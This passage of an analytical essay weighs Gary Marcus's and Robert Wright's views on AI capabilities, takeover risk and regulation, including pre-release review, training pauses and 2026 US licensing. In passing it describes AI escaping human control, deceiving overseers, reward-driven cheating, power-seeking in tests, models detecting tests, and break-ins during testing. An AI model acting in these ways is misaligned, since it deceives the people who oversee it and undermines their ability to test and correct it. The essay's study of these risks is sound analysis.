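| Breaking into computer networks | Advanced technical skill | Little, if failed attempts cost nothing | Enough to work out how the target behaves |
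| Escaping human control | Advanced skill at many tasks | A lot, or the ability to notice and repair mistakes | Enough to handle new situations and predict people's reactions |

None of these risks requires experience. The crash with the jet also shows that poor understanding can make a system dangerous. Poor understanding is reassuring only where the harm requires competence, and even then it depends on how the attack works. A hacking program that succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts has about a 92 per cent chance of getting into at least one of 50 similar targets, if the attempts are independent. But if a plan has 100 steps that all have to work, a system that gets each one right 99 per cent of the time will finish the plan only about 37 per cent of the time, unless it can recover from its mistakes.

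Marcus's evidence of brittleness counts against an imminent takeover, because a takeover would involve a long series of unfamiliar steps. Theory of mind also matters, because a system that can predict what its overseers will believe is better placed to deceive them. But the evidence of brittleness is reassuring only while systems remain brittle, and Marcus accepts that he could be wrong about how far LLMs will go.

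### Marcus's forecasts and the record of 2026

Marcus told Wright that by 2030 people would regret having put nearly everything into transformers. He wrote again about the limits of the approach in a New York Times essay in September 2025. Since then AI has done things that few people would expect from a system that only approximates how people use words.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. In November, OpenAI released an AI proof that the fastest possible way to multiply two very large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps. Many researchers had expected the exponent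 to be 2, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was also proved with AI that month.

Broader measures have risen too. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is roughly four months' progress. A week later Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

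Marcus's reply, which he gave to Greene, is that most recent progress has come from the "harness", the software around an LLM, and that "that harness is really symbolic AI". He was referring to loops, conditional rules and interpreters that run Python code. His point has some merit. OpenAI released the Unique Games proof with a version for Lean, a fully symbolic program that checks every logical step by explicit rules.

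But these systems are hybrids in a weaker sense than Marcus might have hoped. A neural network still writes the code or the proof, and it uses symbolic tools much as a person uses a calculator. Reasoning models also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a network when a program can confirm that its answer is right. These methods go beyond simple scaling without returning to symbolic AI. Marcus seems right that bigger text predictors would need help from other methods. If he meant that transformers would have to be replaced before AI could do original work, the proofs are strong evidence against him. His complaint that the field should have tried other approaches sooner is harder to judge, because nobody knows what those approaches would have produced with the same money.

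The progress has also been uneven. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. A mathematical proof is verifiable, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether a foreign policy is wise. If a model finds a valid proof once in a thousand attempts, a checker can discard the other 999, so the system can solve a famous problem without being reliable.

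The difference between tasks that are easy to verify and those that aren't is independent of whether models understand, and it doesn't separate dangerous tasks from safe ones. Breaking into a network is fairly easy to verify, since the attacker soon finds out whether it worked, so training can improve that skill quickly. Gaining and keeping power over people who resist is much more open-ended, and success at proofs is weaker evidence of how soon an AI system could do it.

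## Wright's long-run worry and the case for slowing AI

Wright argues that ordinary incentives already favour the traits that would make later AI systems hard to control. His case for slowing AI doesn't depend on how soon a system could seize power. He makes it in *The God Test*, published on 23 June 2026, and in interviews about the book. He starts with how companies train and sell models, then turns to rivalry between companies and between nations, and ends by calling for slower development and more international cooperation.

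### Selection in training and in the market

Wright thinks AI evolves in two senses. The first is training. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve*, he describes LLM training as at least as much natural selection as learning, because it produces in months the kind of mental equipment that took biological evolution millions of years. Rozenshtein and Wright (2026), on the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws*, discuss how image-recognition networks develop edge detectors, as the human brain did, without being told to look for edges.

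Training can also favour behaviour that nobody wanted, if that behaviour earns reward. Suppose a model cheats on 1 per cent of its attempts at a task, and cheating scores so well that each round of training doubles the odds of it. The odds start at 1 to 99. After seven rounds they are 128 to 99, and the model cheats 56 per cent of the time. But if the developers catch the cheating and mark it down, training makes it rarer.

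The second kind of evolution takes place in the market, where customers choose among finished models. "Evolution asks not what traits are possible, but what traits get selected," Wright writes, and he doesn't expect alignment researchers to decide which traits those are. Someone who sends an AI agent to negotiate doesn't want it to admit that nobody else has made an offer. A company that tells an agent to raise revenue through social media will do better if the agent can spot powerful people and win their favour. Businesses also want agents that work for long periods without supervision, because they cost less than employees. So people would pay for systems that deceive or seek power even if AI had no such tendency of its own.

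Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who interviewed Wright for his newsletter, Executive Functions, raised the opposite possibility, that well-aligned models might have the advantage because serious customers need to rely on their agents. Wright expects a trade-off between autonomy and reliability, and thinks a company whose rival accepts more risk will feel pressure to do the same.

Both may be right, because customers have good reason to reject a model that lies to them but much less reason to reject a negotiator that lies to others on their behalf. The danger is that a model trained to deceive others will also deceive its customers. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, who co-wrote a paper on the subject, told Wright that models rewarded for cheating in training can start cheating more broadly. Developers can reduce this effect by telling the model that cheating is allowed in that particular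 exercise. However, an Anthropic researcher told Labenz that training models in long competitive exercises, where deception often helps, would probably cause trouble.

### Does the comparison with evolution hold?

Wright says that Steven Pinker, who supervised Marcus's graduate work, doubts that comparing biological and technological evolution is very useful. Wright accepts that ideas and inventions are much messier than genes. His basic claim is that traits that help a technology get copied will become more common. For example, scissors are sharp because people stop making dull ones. He admits that this is a tautology, so it can't be used to predict which traits will spread.

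Goldsmith pointed out another difference, that genes spread without anyone choosing the result, whereas people decide which AI systems to build and buy. Wright agreed, and said one of the most important points in his book was that people are the environment in which AI evolves and can think about what they are selecting.

The comparison also fits some kinds of training better than others. When an LLM learns to predict text, training repeatedly adjusts one network, without a population of rival networks that reproduce. Reinforcement learning is closer to selection, since the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. But Wright's warning depends only on the more modest claim that rewards shape behaviour and customers shape products, and that both sometimes favour dangerous traits. There would be little point in asking anyone to slow AI down if it evolved as blindly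 as genes do, because no one would be directing its development.

### Rivalry between companies and countries

Competition gives companies a reason to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Wright cites OpenAI's response when a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed its American rivals. OpenAI said it would bring forward a release of its own, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety showed Wright that OpenAI had not followed its usual safety procedures. No catastrophe followed, and this is only one case, but it shows how a rival's success can weaken a company's commitments.

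Wright worries more about rivalry between the United States and China. He draws on *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. If both countries believe that the first superintelligence will bring total dominance, the one that is slightly behind has a reason to strike before its rival builds it, perhaps by launching a cyberattack or bombing data centres. Goldsmith doubted that the United States would use such dominance to overthrow the Chinese government, since chaos in China would be a disaster for the world economy. Wright replied that what matters is whether China fears it. That is a good answer about motive, but a government would also have to weigh the risk of starting a nuclear war.

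Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks democracies need to reach superintelligence first. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Robert Wright sees an ‘earthquake’ coming from AI*, reports that Wright calls this a "suicidal ideology", though he thinks Amodei is sincere. Labenz told Wright that the case for racing, as he understands it, is that alignment may be too hard without help from powerful AI, so a responsible company should build a lead and then use it to slow down at the critical moment. Labenz guessed that the lead might be three to six months, in 2028 or 2029, and said he didn't like the odds. Wright answered that if the moment is so delicate, people should want more time to prepare for it.

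He also thinks a race could produce the authoritarianism it is supposed to prevent. Rapid AI progress would disrupt work, family life and politics, and frightened people often turn to strong leaders, who could then use AI to watch and control everyone else. Wright expects China to contain the disorder better than the United States would. This part of his argument is speculative because it assumes the disruption will be severe and governments will fail to manage it.

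### What Wright fears most

Rozenshtein divides the dangers in the book into two kinds, people using AI to do harm and AI going rogue, and says Wright seems more concerned with the second. Wright agrees that he gave it more space, but says this is partly because people need more persuading about it. He considers near-term disruption "in a way more important" and is more confident that it will happen. Even if everyone who loses a job finds another, he expects a jolt when many people have to look for work at once.

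Wright's estimates fit this order. When Shapira asked for his p(doom) in *Robert Wright's New Book, The God Test, Launches Today*, he put the chance of human extinction within a century closer to 5 per cent than to zero. But he put the chance that things will get "really bad" within a few decades above 50 per cent, and called it disturbingly likely that life will be dystopian within about eight years.

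Wright and Marcus disagree less about doom than they seem to. Marcus puts the chance at 3 per cent, and a gap of a point or two between two guesses means very little. Both men expect serious harm well before any takeover, but they differ more over what will cause it. Marcus worries about systems that people trust although they don't work properly, while much of the disruption Wright expects would come from systems that work well. After his treatment for throat cancer, Wright showed several chatbots a confusing medical report, and Claude worked out that the radiologist had left out the word "no" before "abnormalities found". Wright told Lichtenberg that AI doesn't have to be perfect to replace people, particularly when it is cheaper and faster.

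Wright used to dismiss the takeover scenario. When he interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2010, he asked why a machine would want power, since the human desire for it comes from evolution. The usual answer is that power is useful for almost any goal, so a system that pursues goals could seek power without an evolved desire for it. Wright now takes this argument seriously, partly because AI systems have since used deception and sought power in tests. A segment of his podcast is titled "Why Bob stopped being an AI doom skeptic" (Wright 2026, *Is AI Humanity’s Last Exam?*). He is still less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, and says only that he can't find a way to rule the scenario out.

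### What Wright wants to slow down

Wright's general rule is "the slower, the better". AI companies object that regulation would slow them down, which he considers "a feature, not a bug". He told Shapira that he would support a temporary pause in large training runs if each country could see that the others were complying. He doesn't think a pause would stop progress, because companies could still find new uses for existing models.

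One objection to slowing AI is that China would carry on. Wright replies that the United States can't protect itself by winning a race, because some dangers, including engineered diseases and self-spreading hacking programs, cross borders whatever any one country does. He thinks a pause in the largest training runs would be the easiest agreement to check, because the computing centres they need are hard to hide. Finer controls would require more openness. He hopes "organic transparency", the openness that comes from trade and scientific contact, would supplement formal inspections. He prefers "global governance" to "world government" because he wants power to stay as decentralised as possible.

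Goldsmith thought this very unlikely to work in time. In his view, the treaty banning biological weapons has failed because the same research can serve peaceful or military ends and much of it happens in private or university laboratories. AI poses many similar problems, and agreements among some 190 countries take decades. Wright conceded that he wasn't optimistic, but he had some hope that a near miss would frighten governments into cooperating. He also placed some hope in the talks on AI that the United States and China had recently agreed to hold, although these focused on misuse by terrorists and other third parties.

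Goldsmith's objection is strong against a comprehensive system of global rules but weaker against a short pause in the biggest training runs, because only a few countries could carry out such runs. The pause would become harder to enforce if researchers learned to build equally capable models with less computing power. The national pause that Wright called for in November would be easier to adopt than a treaty, but it would face the objection about China more directly.

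### The 2024 exchange and Marcus's proposals

Listeners' comments suggest that Wright was already defending the idea of slowing AI when he spoke to Marcus in February 2024. One listener told Wright he was wrong to think a slowdown was possible, because the whole world was trying to accelerate AI and investors were putting billions into it. The same listener objected to a tax on AI, though Wright may not have proposed one. No listener mentions Marcus's view on whether AI can or should be slowed.

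Marcus signed the 2023 pause letter to gain time, but his main proposals are about how companies release AI. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that the government should require a safety review before wide deployment, like the one the Food and Drug Administration carries out for medicines. He also asked for an agency that could monitor systems after release and recall them, and suggested an international AI safety body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

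In his 2024 book *Taming Silicon Valley*, Marcus again argues for independent oversight, including outside audits. Hendrix (2024), in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, quotes his complaint in the book that AI companies expect citizens "to absorb all the negative externalities" of their products. An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it, such as the money a family loses to a fraudster using a cloned voice. Review before release would make companies pay part of the cost of preventing such harm.

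Drug regulators require a company to show that a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular use. Applying this rule to AI would put the burden of proof on the developer, but a general-purpose model has too many uses to test them all. Reviewers would have to choose which ones to test and decide how much harm in one area to accept for benefits in another.

Critics of regulation also warn that it would push development abroad. That is a bigger problem for a tax on research than for Marcus's review, because the review would apply to all products sold in the country, including those built abroad. But it would do little about models that people can download from foreign websites.

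The worry that regulation favours large companies is more serious. A $5 million review would take half the annual revenue of a company that earned $10 million, but only 0.05 per cent of the revenue of one that earned $10 billion. A government could exempt less capable models or subsidise reviews for small firms, though a small firm with a dangerous model would still need a full review.

### One model under both policies

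Suppose a company has just trained a model that answers questions, writes code and operates other software. The model makes mistakes about voting rules, is good at finding security flaws, and can do much of a bookkeeper's job. The table compares Marcus's process, including monitoring after release, with a one-year international pause on training any larger model.

| Harm | Marcus's approval process | One-year pause on larger training runs |
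|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers about voting | Catches common errors before release and some rarer ones afterwards | Misses them, because the model already exists |
| Fraud and propaganda | Can require safeguards, though some users will get round them | Misses them |
| Help with hacking | Can limit the riskiest abilities to approved users | Misses this model but delays more skilled ones |
| Break-ins during the company's own tests | Misses them, because they happen before release | Misses this model's but delays those of larger models |
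| Job losses | Misses them unless reviewers can consider effects on society | Gives people time to adapt, though employers can still use this model |
| Loss of control of a later model | Catches it only if tests reveal the danger in time | Delays it, and helps further only if people use the year well |

Monitoring matters because tests before release can easily miss rare harms. If one answer in 100,000 is dangerous, a test of 10,000 answers has only about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one, but a popular service would give such answers every day. Tests are also less informative if a model behaves differently when it detects them, and Labenz told Wright that current models often do detect them.

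The pause, by contrast, would not make the finished model more accurate or harder to misuse, so the company could start selling it the next day. But it would allow time to deal with problems that no review of a single product can solve, such as the combined effect of many good products on employment.

Marcus's model could cover more of Wright's concerns. The FDA reviews finished medicines, but it also requires companies to get permission before they test new drugs on people. An equivalent rule for AI would require permission to begin a very large training run, or to give a new model access to real computer systems during testing. Such a rule could have prevented break-ins like those Anthropic disclosed in September, and it would let governments slow development when they thought the risk was too high.

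### American practice since June 2026

The United States has moved closer to Marcus's idea than to Wright's, though not in the form Marcus asked for. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a "voluntary framework" for the government to examine the most advanced models before release. Lawfare reports that he had cancelled an earlier signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. The loudest objection was that the order would slow American companies in the race with China. The version he signed twelve days later cut the government's access period from 90 days to 30.

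The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government soon showed it could keep a model off the market. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI, meanwhile, agreed to release GPT-5.6 at first only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

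Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as licensing in practice. The system resembles Marcus's plan in that officials can now examine a model before its public release. But the order is mainly about cybersecurity, so a model that gave voters bad advice could still pass. The system also falls short of Wright's slowdown, because thirty days is a short delay and companies can keep training the next model while they wait.

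RANE, a risk-analysis company, warns that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Anthropic got its models back after 19 days, so that episode alone probably reduced its technical lead only slightly. But customers who lose a service without warning have a reason to look for a more dependable supplier, perhaps a foreign one.

Wright welcomed the administration's new willingness to review models as a sign that policy can change quickly, but he called the power a "two-edged sword". The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a company that can't earn money from a model until the White House approves it may have to grant political favours in return. The kind of agency Marcus wants could abuse its position in the same way, so it would need published standards and some independence from the president.

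The present system offers little protection of that sort. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but didn't publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reports that officials were still withholding the details three months later. A June post on the forum LessWrong, *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, criticized the government for classifying the details, which most AI company employees lacked the security clearance to read.
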